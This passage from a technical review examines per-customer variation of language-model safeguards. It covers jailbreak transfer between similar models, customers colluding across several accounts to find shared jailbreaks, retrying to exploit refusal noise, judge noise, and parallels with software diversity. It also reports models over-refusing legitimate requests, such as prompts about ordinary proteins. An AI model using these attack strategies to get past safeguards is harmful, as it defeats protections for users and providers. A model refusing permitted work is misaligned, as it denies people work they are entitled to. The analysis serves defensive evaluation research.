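The key alone cannot stop a jailbreak, because before fine-tuning the altered model responds to every prompt, including jailbreaks, as the original does. Any protection must come from the fine-tuning, which starts from different parameters and so produces a model that behaves differently. Two operators who fine-tuned on the same data with different keys might therefore get different decisions on borderline requests. The attacker in the test has only the public original, so the test does not show how well jailbreaks transfer from one keyed copy to another.

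### Similar models share jailbreaks

Customers want copies that respond consistently to legitimate requests, but the provider wants copies that fail on different jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) suggests that these aims conflict. Angell et al. tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, with ten responses to each prompt.

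The study measured how similar two models were by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two lists overlapped. It measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

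Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, using three pairs from different families. The models became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that making two models more alike can increase transfer.

Salting might still be an exception. Angell and colleagues did not study copies that developers had deliberately changed to refuse differently. A salted model could process harmless prompts much like the original but respond differently to jailbreaks, and Vörös's results for GCG suffixes are consistent with this. But many of the jailbreaks in Angell and colleagues' collection use methods such as role-play or translation, and changing the refusal direction may be less effective against those.

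### Image classifiers for different buyers

Researchers had already tried giving each customer a different copy of an image classifier. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021; presented at the ASIA CCS security conference in 2023) considers a company that sells a classifier to many buyers, one of whom wants to attack another. The attacker might, for example, test altered road signs on their own self-driving car, then leave one where a different car will pass. They can test their own copy extensively but get only one or a few chances against the victim's.

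The simplest way to make different copies is to train each from scratch with different random choices. Zhang and colleagues also proposed two methods that need less computation because they modify a finished model. One adds a component, controlled by a secret seed, that creates decoy weaknesses in different places in each copy. An attacker's search tends to find a decoy, which another copy probably lacks. The other method links each label to another label chosen at random, so that a change to a picture affects the scores of both.

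They tested the copies on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German road sign pictures. The table shows how often an altered picture that fooled one copy also fooled another. It covers two of the three attacks and the better of the two decoy designs.

| Difference between copies | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, GeoDA | GTSRB, HopSkipJump | GTSRB, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
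| Linked labels | 34.0% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Decoys | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Separate training and decoys | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the road-sign result for HopSkipJump, where decoys reduced transfer to 0.5%. With separate training alone, transfer was 6.5% according to their abstract and 7.0% according to their detailed results. Under GeoDA, separate training alone did about as well as decoys on the same road signs. Linked labels did worse than separate training in three of these four tests.

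The copies were still easy to attack directly. The HopSkipJump attack fooled the attacker's own decoy copy on 96.4% of the road signs that the copy had classified correctly. Per-deployment variation in language models should likewise protect other customers without making the attacker's own copy any safer.

Linking labels would not help a simple safeguard classifier. A classifier with *n* labels allows at most *n*! arrangements, so one that chooses only between "allow" and "block" has two, one of which changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy labels to models with few classes, but they did not test this on text.

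The low transfer rates for separate training may also depend on the attacks, which search for a small change that barely fools the attacker's copy. Such a change can easily fail on a copy with a slightly different decision boundary. Angell and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where a jailbreak that works more reliably on one model is more likely to work on another. A provider that measures transfer only with jailbreaks that barely work could therefore overestimate its protection.

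### Customers who collude

An attacker can get around per-deployment variation by obtaining several copies. They might open accounts under different names or cooperate with other customers. Zhang and colleagues call this a collusion attack. A jailbreak that works on several copies probably exploits something they have in common, so it is more likely to work on a copy the attacker has never seen.

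Suppose that 2% of the jailbreaks an attacker finds on one copy exploit a weakness shared by every copy, and that each remaining jailbreak has an independent 5% chance of working on any other copy. Of 1,000 jailbreaks that work on the first copy, about 69 also work on a second, and about 22 of those work on a third, including the 20 that work on every copy.

| Copies on which the jailbreak has worked | Chance that it works on an unseen copy |
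|---|---|
| 1 | about 7% |
| 2 | about 33% |
| 3 | about 90% |

The provider would measure a low transfer rate of 7%, but an attacker with three accounts could achieve a much higher one. This depends heavily on the shared 2%. If the copies had no weakness in common, checking more of them would not help the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tested collusion by attacking the average of several copies, which tends to cancel out their individual differences. They kept only pictures that fooled every copy in the group, then tried them on a new copy. With more copies in the group, the pictures fooled the new copy more often and the extra protection from decoys fell roughly linearly, though adding decoys still worked better than separate training alone. The attackers had full knowledge of the copies' internals, so customers who can only send requests should find the attack harder. But Zhang and colleagues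 tested only one attack, which they designed themselves and call preliminary.

Protection also depends on the number of variants. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier methods that train copies together to make them differ had produced only two to six. If a provider assigned six variants at random, an attacker with one account would have a one-in-six chance of having the same variant as a particular victim, and any jailbreak that worked on the attacker's copy would then work on the victim's. Hundreds of variants would almost eliminate that risk but would not remove weaknesses that all variants share.

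Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving customers different copies might also help a seller trace an attack. An altered picture could carry signs of the copy the attacker used to develop it, which might deter attackers who bought the model under their own names. Buyers who pooled their copies could blur those signs, just as people can combine several watermarked copies of a film to remove the watermark.

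### Replacing a copy after a leak

Variants can also accumulate over time. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an attacker steals an image classifier, the owner replaces it, and the replacement is stolen too. This resembles rotation, except that the owner changes models after a leak instead of on a schedule. Ding and colleagues assume that the owner notices each leak.

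They trained 50 candidate versions from scratch, each time adding artificial images unrelated to the task to the training data. After each leak, they attacked the remaining candidates using all the stolen versions and deployed the one that resisted best. Eight versions built this way were fairly resistant to attacks based on any one other version, with average transfer rates of 19% on CIFAR-10, 13% on pictures of skin lesions and 2% on faces.

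An attacker who combined all the earlier versions did much better. On CIFAR-10, attacks based on the first seven versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter that screens for inputs developed on a leaked version reduced this to 22.5%.

These attackers knew everything about the old versions, whereas a customer of a hosted language model usually sees only its responses. The 75.2% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a provider that rotates safeguards without leaking them. But rotation lets a patient attacker study one variant after another, so an attacker with a single account could eventually gain some of the advantages of collusion.

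### What the copies cost

The three tests of deliberately different copies that give figures for their costs cover only some of them.

| Work | Costs measured | Costs not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Vörös | MMLU accuracy | False refusals, agreement between copies, training time, testing effort, customer support |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy, training time, storage, response time | Agreement between copies, testing effort, customer support |
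| Ding and colleagues | Accuracy, training time | Agreement between versions, testing effort, customer support |

Tan and colleagues report that their secret-key defense preserves each copy's performance on the operator's task, but this doesn't show whether two copies make the same decisions. Angell and colleagues compared existing models and had no defense of their own, so they couldn't measure a defense's drawbacks.

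Accuracy changed little in the image experiments. Decoys lowered it from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on road signs. Ding and colleagues' versions lost less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and faces. They gained almost two points on skin lesions, perhaps because the artificial images compensated for a small training set.

Equally accurate copies can still disagree. Two copies that are each right 94.5% of the time could make exactly the same mistakes, or they could make mistakes on completely different pictures and disagree on 11% of all the pictures. A borderline request such as the triage question may have no agreed right answer against which to measure accuracy. To measure disagreement, the provider would have to send the same legitimate requests to pairs of copies and count how often one answers and the other refuses.

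The amount of computation required varied widely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training a separate copy took 3,800 seconds and needed about 78 megabytes of storage. Decoys needed no extra training and used 2 kilobytes of storage per copy, but they added 0.4 milliseconds to a response time of 3.5 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues had to train 50 models to choose eight.

Full copies of a language model are much larger. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies for 1,000 customers would need about 14 terabytes. Serving the copies could cost more than storing them, because the provider can't process different customers' requests together on one model. The provider could avoid much of this expense by keeping a single model and varying only a small classifier or add-on, but neither Vörös nor Tan and colleagues tested that.

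Customer support would also become more complicated, because a fix for a false refusal on one copy might not work on another.

A provider might reduce disagreements between copies by adapting Ding and colleagues' selection method. It could generate more copies than it needs, test them on jailbreaks and legitimate borderline requests, and keep those that share few jailbreaks but agree on most of the legitimate requests. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that such copies may be hard to find.

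## Refusals that change from one run to the next

Two copies of a model can disagree about a borderline request, and a single copy may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Measuring the effect of a randomized safeguard therefore requires knowing how often decisions change without one.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how refusals change from one run to the next in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The test used 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without jailbreaks. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

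Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. Each single-temperature column in the table covers five runs.

| Model | Flip rate, all 20 runs | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

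The flip rate treats a request with one odd response out of 20 the same as a request with an even split, and it can only rise as the tester adds runs. Larsen therefore also calculates a stability index for each request:

stability index = (responses with the most common label) / (all responses).

A request with 20 identical labels scores 1. One with 11 partial answers, 7 full answers and 2 refusals scores 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. Depending on the model, 7% to 12% of requests were unstable.

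The average index across the four models was 0.946. If *S* is a request's index, the chance that two randomly chosen runs get different labels is between 1 − *S* and 2(1 − *S*), so the average chance was roughly 5% to 11%. Someone who sends a request twice is therefore much less likely to notice a change than someone who sends it as many times as the study did. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

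### Why copyright requests flip most

A model's decision changes most often when it is about equally likely to refuse or answer. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and compared how stable Llama 3.1 8B's decisions were in each category.

| Category | Requests | Average index | Share unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
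| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

About 100 of the model's 125 or so unstable requests concerned copyright. Larsen suggests that the model's training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm. Copyright requests also leave room for compromise, since a model asked for a chapter of a novel can refuse, summarize it or quote a few lines, and the judge may label each response differently. The categories are rough. The unstable requests in the table add up to more than 125, which suggests that some matched keywords for several categories.

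Decisions tended to be slightly more stable for requests with obvious warning words such as "bomb" and "hack", and slightly less stable for requests of several sentences, but both correlations were weak. The vulnerability triage question is more like the copyright requests than a request for a bomb, because it falls between what a provider allows and what it blocks.

The percentages do not carry over to the triage question. Every request in the test was harmful, so the flips show how consistently a model refuses what it should, but do not directly measure false refusals. The models were small and ran without a system prompt or a separate classifier. Nobody had deliberately randomized their safeguards, so the flips are background variation, and a randomized safeguard would add to it.

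Larsen also estimated how an attacker could exploit that noise. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one run complied fully. For half of these, an attacker would need no more than two tries on average, which means that the model complied at least half the time. Larsen takes this to mean that instability creates openings even for requests that a model usually refuses, but in many of these cases the model did not usually refuse.

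### Legitimate requests on newer models

Evidence on legitimate requests is thinner and comes from studies designed to measure something else. Jordan (2026) screened thousands of prompts from public benchmarks for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 study of persuasion techniques. Most came from collections of harmless requests that look harmful, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, and the rest were controversial or openly harmful. Six models responded to every prompt once: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Jordan then sent each refused prompt, except the harmful ones, four more times to the model that had refused it.

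In that second round, 399 of the 4,518 refusals (about 9%) led to a mixture of refusals and other responses, with between 9 and 144 such cases per model. Blocks by a provider's classifier did not count as refusals.

The true share of inconsistent decisions is probably higher. Jordan did not repeat prompts that a model had answered at first, so the screening would have missed a prompt with a 10% chance of refusal nine times in ten. A prompt that a model refused once and then answered four times did not count as mixed either. Still, the 399 cases amount to only about 1% of the combinations of model and non-harmful prompt in the screening. On these benchmarks, new models rarely refused, but some of their refusals would have disappeared on a second try.

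*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts and ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. A third of the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Models refused between 0% and 91.5% of those runs.

Weidener and colleagues do not report how often repeated runs of one prompt disagreed, but their comparison of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, puts a limit on it. Suppose the two models refuse a given prompt with probabilities *a* and *b*. One run of each gives different decisions with probability

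*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) = *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)².

The expression *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) on the right is the chance that two runs of the same model disagree, averaged over the two models. The remaining term cannot be negative, so two runs of one model should disagree no more often, on average, than a run of Opus 4.5 and a run of Opus 4.6. The two models disagreed in only 6 of 703 matched runs, or 0.9%. Leaving out the highest-risk prompts, which both models refused every time, raises the figure to about 1.3%.

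These two models were consistent, but each refused about a third of the runs on ordinary human proteins, almost always for the same proteins. The consistency could come from a separate, fixed classifier that reads only the prompt, since the random choice of words in the response would not affect it. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which they think fits a filter with a few standard messages better than case-by-case decisions.

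Updates and operators' instructions changed far more decisions than chance did. Opus 4.7 decided differently from Opus 4.6 in 113 of 703 matched runs, and 112 of those changes were new refusals. The refusal rate for ordinary human proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. In a smaller test with 36 prompts, changing the system prompt moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. If two products give a customer different answers, the model version and the operator's instructions are probably likelier causes than random sampling.

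An average refusal rate can hide changes in individual decisions. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests how models respond to prompts in plain and encoded text, repeated its runs at temperature 0. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and refusal decisions changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores barely moved. A provider that tracked only its refusal rate would have seen almost no change, even though some users had lost an answer and others had gained one.

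### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

When safeguards vary by deployment, equally accurate ones can still disagree about a particular request. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens among classifiers that detect toxic posts. They trained one classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. They did the same with another classifier and kept 16 of 20 versions.

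| | 35 versions of one classifier | 16 versions of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which any two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

A provider would need both figures. If it gave each of 35 customers a different one of these 35 classifiers, about a third of posts would get different decisions from at least two of them, and its support staff would have to deal with the resulting complaints. But any two customers who compared results would find different decisions on only about 8% of posts. Adding variants raises the first figure but leaves the second about the same.

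The test posts were hard to classify. The published model's accuracy on the four collections ranged from 58% to 83%, and some of the collections were deliberately difficult. More accurate safeguards would have fewer errors to disagree about. Versions disagreed most on posts that divided the human annotators, but they also disagreed on some posts on which the annotators all agreed, so ambiguity was only part of the cause.

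The rate of disagreement varied with the group a post targeted. For the classifier with 35 versions, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts received conflicting decisions, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist posts. For the other classifier, the rate for racist posts was more than twice the rate for misogynist or misandrist ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues give 38% for posts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist posts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Inconsistent decisions about abuse give its targets less reliable protection. Members of a group can also have legitimate posts removed, for example when they use a word among themselves that outsiders use as a slur.

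Language models trained with different seeds can also differ in which questions they decline to answer. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared small models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The rate at which one model answered where another had declined ranged from 1.7% to 22.9% across pairs. These models were abstaining from questions, not refusing for safety reasons, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with safeguards.

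### Is it unfair to treat the same request differently?

Gomez and colleagues think such inconsistency is wrong in itself. They compare a moderation system to a judge who decides some cases by flipping a coin. In their view, that is unjust even when the verdict is correct, because no rule produced it and nobody can explain or challenge it. They base this view on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty mainly binds governments, but they argue that its principles also apply indirectly to companies.

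The coin comparison exaggerates how random the decisions were. On the posts that divided the 35 versions, the average split was about 14% to 86%, or roughly 5 versions against 30, so a majority vote would usually give the same result. Gomez and colleagues would reply that the size of the effect doesn't matter, since they object to any decision that depends on a seed.

A philosopher and a legal scholar have argued instead for making decisions less uniform, with hiring and lending as their examples. In their view, an employer doesn't wrong an applicant merely by using a poor selection rule, because it mostly harms its own interests and the applicant can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same rule, or rules built from the same data, the same person loses every opportunity for no good reason. They call such a system an "algorithmic leviathan". To avoid this, they suggest, for instance,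 keeping several classifiers of similar quality and choosing one at random for each decision.

The two views lead to different conclusions on the triage question. Suppose the provider assigned the vendor's variant at random, and it refuses the question while the in-house assistant answers it. The only explanation anyone can give the security team is that the vendor drew an unlucky variant. A difference that follows from a verification program is easier to defend, because the provider can point to something the vendor lacks. The principle of treating like cases alike therefore counts against random assignment, but it does not rule out different safeguards for different customers.

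A provider could fully meet that demand and still be too strict, for example by refusing the triage question in both products. Consistency did not prevent Opus 4.7 from refusing most prompts about ordinary human proteins. A shared rule can also repeatedly burden the same specialists. Across the four Anthropic models that Weidener and colleagues tested, refusal rates for ordinary human proteins were 10.1% for predicting structure and 83.6% for designing enzymes.

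Variation could help those specialists, but only if they can use another variant. If 10% of variants refuse the triage question and the team has access to three deployments with independently chosen variants, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand. With per-request randomization, the team can try again. The vendor, however, has only one deployment, so random assignment doesn't help it and only shifts refusals to it from other customers.

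Switching to another provider may also help. Thirteen of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused fewer than 7% of runs on ordinary human proteins. A researcher who can choose between models is better off than a job applicant whom every employer screens with the same software, but someone whose employer has approved only one model doesn't have that advantage.

The comparison with hiring fails for harmful requests. When employers make different mistakes, a wrongly rejected applicant gets another chance, and nobody suffers much if one employer occasionally hires a weak candidate. Varying a safeguard's mistakes gives attackers another chance too. If 10% of variants let a harmful request through, an attacker with three deployments has a 27% chance of finding one that does. The argument for variation is therefore strongest for requests that would do little harm if wrongly allowed.

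Random assignment by deployment seems the hardest scheme to defend, because it treats identical requests differently and leaves no remedy for customers who cannot switch deployments. Per-request randomization at least gives everyone the same odds and a chance to retry. A provider that uses per-deployment variation could answer much of the objection by letting customers with a legitimate need request a different variant, though attackers would request one too.

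Both sides could also agree that reliance matters. The critics of the "leviathan" accept that an employer who announces its criteria may owe something to the people who relied on them. A provider that publishes a list of permitted security work is in a similar position. If a customer builds a product because the list covers its use, a random refusal breaks an expectation that the provider created.

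### How many runs it takes to reproduce a jailbreak

Variation also makes it harder to confirm a report. If a researcher reports a jailbreak that works on 10% of runs, an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Those runs take a few minutes if the safeguard is the same across deployments.

Now suppose only one variant in 20 is vulnerable and the report does not identify it. If the engineer picks variants at random and runs the jailbreak 29 times on each, the chance that a given variant is vulnerable and the jailbreak works at least once is 5% × 95.3%, or about 4.8%. The engineer would need to test 62 variants, for a total of 1,798 runs, to have a 95% chance of success.

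A different search method can take far fewer runs. If the engineer can switch to a new random variant on every run, each run has a 0.5% chance of success, and 598 runs are enough. If there are exactly 20 variants and the engineer can test each one, 580 runs are enough.

| What the tester can do | Variants tried | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Test the variant named in the report | 1 | 29 |
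| Test every variant on a list of 20 | 20 | 580 |
| Draw a new random variant for each run | up to 598 | 598 |
| Draw random variants and run each 29 times | 62 | 1,798 |

The provider's engineers can probably choose variants freely, so they could manage with about 600 runs, or with 29 if the system records which variant answered. But outside researchers might need accounts in 62 different deployments if the safeguards vary by deployment, and using those accounts would make them look much like attackers.

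False refusals cause the same problem. A customer whose variant refuses the triage question sees the refusal every time, but an engineer who tries it on another variant may get an answer and close the complaint. If 10% of variants refuse the question, the engineer would need to try 29 randomly chosen variants for a 95% chance of seeing a refusal.

Testers who follow existing advice on repeated testing can still miss jailbreaks that work only occasionally. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten for decisions about deployment. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, three runs matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten matched it 97.8% of the time. These run counts are useful for finding out what a model usually does, but the majority label for a jailbreak that works on 10% of runs would be a refusal. Three runs would miss that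 jailbreak completely 73% of the time.

Even with a fixed safeguard, small differences in test setup can change the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision. The attack's success rate varied from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt reduced it to 47%. They also point out that many tests use too few prompts to tell two defenses apart. If half of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

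A researcher who fails to reproduce a result has to rule out chance, a different setup, a different variant and a fix that the provider has already made. The researcher cannot check from outside for variants that the provider has not announced.

### When the judge causes the flip

Part of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen had a second judge label the responses of two of the models. The two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. Most of their disagreements involved partial answers, but Llama 70B labeled 940 responses as refusals that Claude labeled as full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests flipped with Llama 70B as judge, compared with 27.3% with Claude. When Larsen kept only responses the judges agreed on, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as a measure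 of judge noise, because leaving out disputed responses can also remove real changes in the model's behavior.

A cleaner test is to give the judge identical text. Among pairs of responses that matched exactly, the Claude judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5. Even a low error rate matters because one wrong label in 20 is enough to make a request count as a flip. If a judge mislabeled 2% of responses at random, about a third of requests with consistent responses would appear to flip.

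The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the measured flip rates. If the judge's errors were spread evenly across all responses, they would make about 4% of requests appear to flip for Llama 3.1 8B and about 31% for Qwen 2.5. Larsen measured only 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, so the errors must cluster on certain responses, presumably the ambiguous ones. Judge noise probably explains little of Llama's flip rate but could explain much of Qwen 2.5's.

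Judge models can also refuse to rate an item. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how wording affects these models, one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another rated all of them. Testing software may record a refusal as a formatting error and drop the item. Because a judge is more likely to decline sensitive items, the remaining ones no longer represent the whole test.

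Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if it passes several evaluations in a row. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ be the results of *k* evaluations of one jailbreak, with 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The jailbreak's score is the product

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ,

which is 1 only if every result is 1. The attack success rate is then the average score over all prompts. Setting *k* to 1 gives the usual measure.

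Monteuuis and colleagues tried this on four kinds of attack and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, adding evaluations no longer lowered the success rate, so they attribute the whole decline to randomness in the judge. The exact figures are unreliable because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, but the comparison suggests that a published success rate means little without the judge's settings.

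Running the judge at temperature 0 is the simplest remedy, but it only makes the verdicts repeatable, so a judge that misclassifies a response will misclassify it every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts makes the test very strict. If a judge labels a response harmful 90% of the time, the response will receive ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time.

The strict measure suits researchers who want reproducible results, but it understates the danger of jailbreaks against randomized safeguards. A jailbreak that works on 10% of runs would almost never succeed ten times in a row, so it would score close to zero. Yet an attacker who tried it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A provider that used only this measure could make its safeguard look much stronger by adding randomness, even if an attacker who kept trying still got through.

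## Diversified software: testing, signing and crash reports

Software vendors would also struggle to reproduce the problems users report if every user ran a different copy of a program. Researchers have proposed such copies since at least 1993 as a defense against attacks on many computers at once. Their work covers practical difficulties that the experiments on model safeguards left out, including testing, updates and crash reports.

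### How different copies stop an exploit

An exploit is an input that takes advantage of a bug. Many exploits begin with a memory error, such as writing more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The attacker uses the overflow to change the address of the code the program will run next. Modern operating systems normally block code inserted as data, so attackers string together short fragments of the program's own code instead. They need the exact address of each fragment. If everyone runs identical copies of the program, attackers can find the addresses in their own copy and use them to attack everyone else's.

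Automated software diversity moves the fragments around without changing what the program does. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, can shuffle the functions, insert instructions that do nothing, or add random padding to the stack, where functions keep their temporary data. A random seed determines these choices, so the same source, tools and seed produce the same copy again. Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015) report in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* that their compiler disrupted up to 99.99% of the fragments.

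This protection has two limits. An attacker who collects several copies can look for fragments that stayed in the same place in all of them, much like the colluding customers described earlier. If the flaw is in the program's logic, such as a missing password check, diversity does not help, because every copy has the same logic.

### Who pays for the copies

A vendor can diversify a program before distributing it, or leave that to the user's computer. The survey *SoK: Automated Software Diversity* (Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, 2014) compares the two approaches.

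| | Before distribution | At installation | At loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the computation | Vendor or app store | User, once | User, at every start |
| Files the vendor distributes | One per user | One | One |
| Code signature | Vendor signs each copy | Fails if the file changes | Stays valid |

A code signature lets an operating system check who made a program and whether anyone has altered it. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so rearranging the file during installation invalidates it. Randomizing the program as it loads keeps the signature valid, because only the version in memory changes.

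Building the copies in advance can be cheap. Homescu and colleagues estimated that a million different builds of the Firefox browser would cost $7,020 to $13,520 at April 2013 cloud prices, or about a cent each. Storing them would take 38 terabytes and cost $103 a day. The build estimate already includes a 60% saving in compilation time from doing the shared early steps only once.

Distributing unique copies is more awkward, because download networks are set up to copy one file many times. The vendor needs a stockpile of copies, and some may go unused when the next version comes out. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz suggest in *Security through Diversity* (2014) that an app store could do all of this out of sight of developers and users. If stocks ran low, the store could give two people the same copy, which would reduce security slightly.

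When users' computers do the randomizing, users or malware can switch it off, and attackers can target the tool that performs it. Randomizing copies before distribution can also help a vendor trace piracy, because each file can be linked to a purchase.

A provider that hosts a language model avoids the distribution problem because customers never download the safeguard. But it can't share the work with users' computers, so it has to do the work for every variant itself.

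### Why address randomization spread

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads a program's code and data at random starting addresses. In 2014, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues described it as the only probabilistic defense in actual use.

ASLR isn't especially strong, because it shifts a whole block of code by the same amount. Two functions 4,000 bytes apart in the file are still 4,000 bytes apart in memory, so an attacker who learns the address of one can work out the other. Older 32-bit systems also had so few possible positions that an attacker could guess the right one. Homescu and colleagues cite an attack that took 216 seconds on a computer from 2004.

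ASLR's main advantage was that it caused very little disruption. Everyone still received the same signed file. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues cite measurements showing that it slowed programs by about 2% on 64-bit systems and 9% on 32-bit ones. They also note that security techniques rarely catch on if they slow programs by more than 5% to 10%. Threatpost, a security news site, reported that the researchers behind a later method thought ASLR had been chosen more for its compatibility with compilers and operating systems than for its security.

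Slower performance alone does not explain why uniquely compiled copies were not widely adopted. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz had cut the slowdown from 5% to about 1% by making fewer changes to the most frequently used code, and they expected diversified software to reach the commercial market within three years. But Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2017), in *∆Breakpad*, still found that only a few very simple schemes had caught on. In their experience, developers liked the stronger protection but could not accept its effects on development and customer support. These are the impressions of researchers who build such tools, not a survey of vendors, so it is hard to say which problem mattered most.

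The history of selfrando, a defense for the privacy-focused Tor Browser, fits their explanation. Selfrando shuffles a program's functions individually, which makes it harder to get around than ASLR, but it does so when the program loads. Help Net Security's *Tor Project tests new tool for foiling deanonymization attacks* describes how the build process adds a small library and a record of the functions to the program. At startup, the library runs first, reorders the functions in memory and hands control to the program. TU Darmstadt's *selfrando hardens the Tor browser* reports a slowdown below 1% and states that the method needs no changes to build tools or processes. According to *Selfrando*, the 2016 paper that introduced it, the Tor Project decided to include it in its hardened releases, which were then in field testing.

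Among safeguards for language models, the random tags and separators described earlier are most like ASLR, since they add little overhead and are not meant to affect the model's decisions. Salting a model or assigning classifiers at random is more like shipping unique copies of a program, with the added risk that the copies make different decisions.

### Reproducible builds

Unique copies also conflict with reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code with the specified tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build the program independently and compare hashes (short fingerprints) of their files. If the vendor's hash differs from everyone else's, someone may have tampered with the vendor's build machine.

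If every user has a different copy, the hashes differ even when nobody has tampered with the software. A vendor could give each user the seed for their copy, so that they could rebuild it and compare the hashes. But each user's check would cover only their own copy, and an attacker who stole a user's seed could also rebuild that copy and prepare an exploit for it.

Randomizing a program when it loads avoids the conflict, because all users can still receive the same file. The Tor Project could therefore add selfrando and keep publishing reproducible builds. *Bug 20683* (Koppen, 2017) added selfrando to the test versions for 64-bit Linux through the build files for Gitian, the tool the project used at the time to make its builds reproducible.

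Customers of a hosted model have no file to compare, so if its decisions change, they can't tell whether they got a new variant or an unannounced update unless the provider tells them which variant they have.

### Reading a crash report from a unique copy

Abrath and colleagues worked out how to handle crash reports, starting from Breakpad, a Google tool that many applications use to report crashes. When a vendor builds a program, it also produces a symbol file, which lists the source line behind each stretch of machine code and contains the information needed to read the stack. The vendor keeps this file and ships only the program. After a crash, Breakpad sends the vendor the contents of the stack and the processor's registers. The vendor's server looks up the addresses in the symbol file and produces a stack trace, a readable list of the functions that were running. It then compares the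 trace with earlier ones and alerts developers only to new problems.

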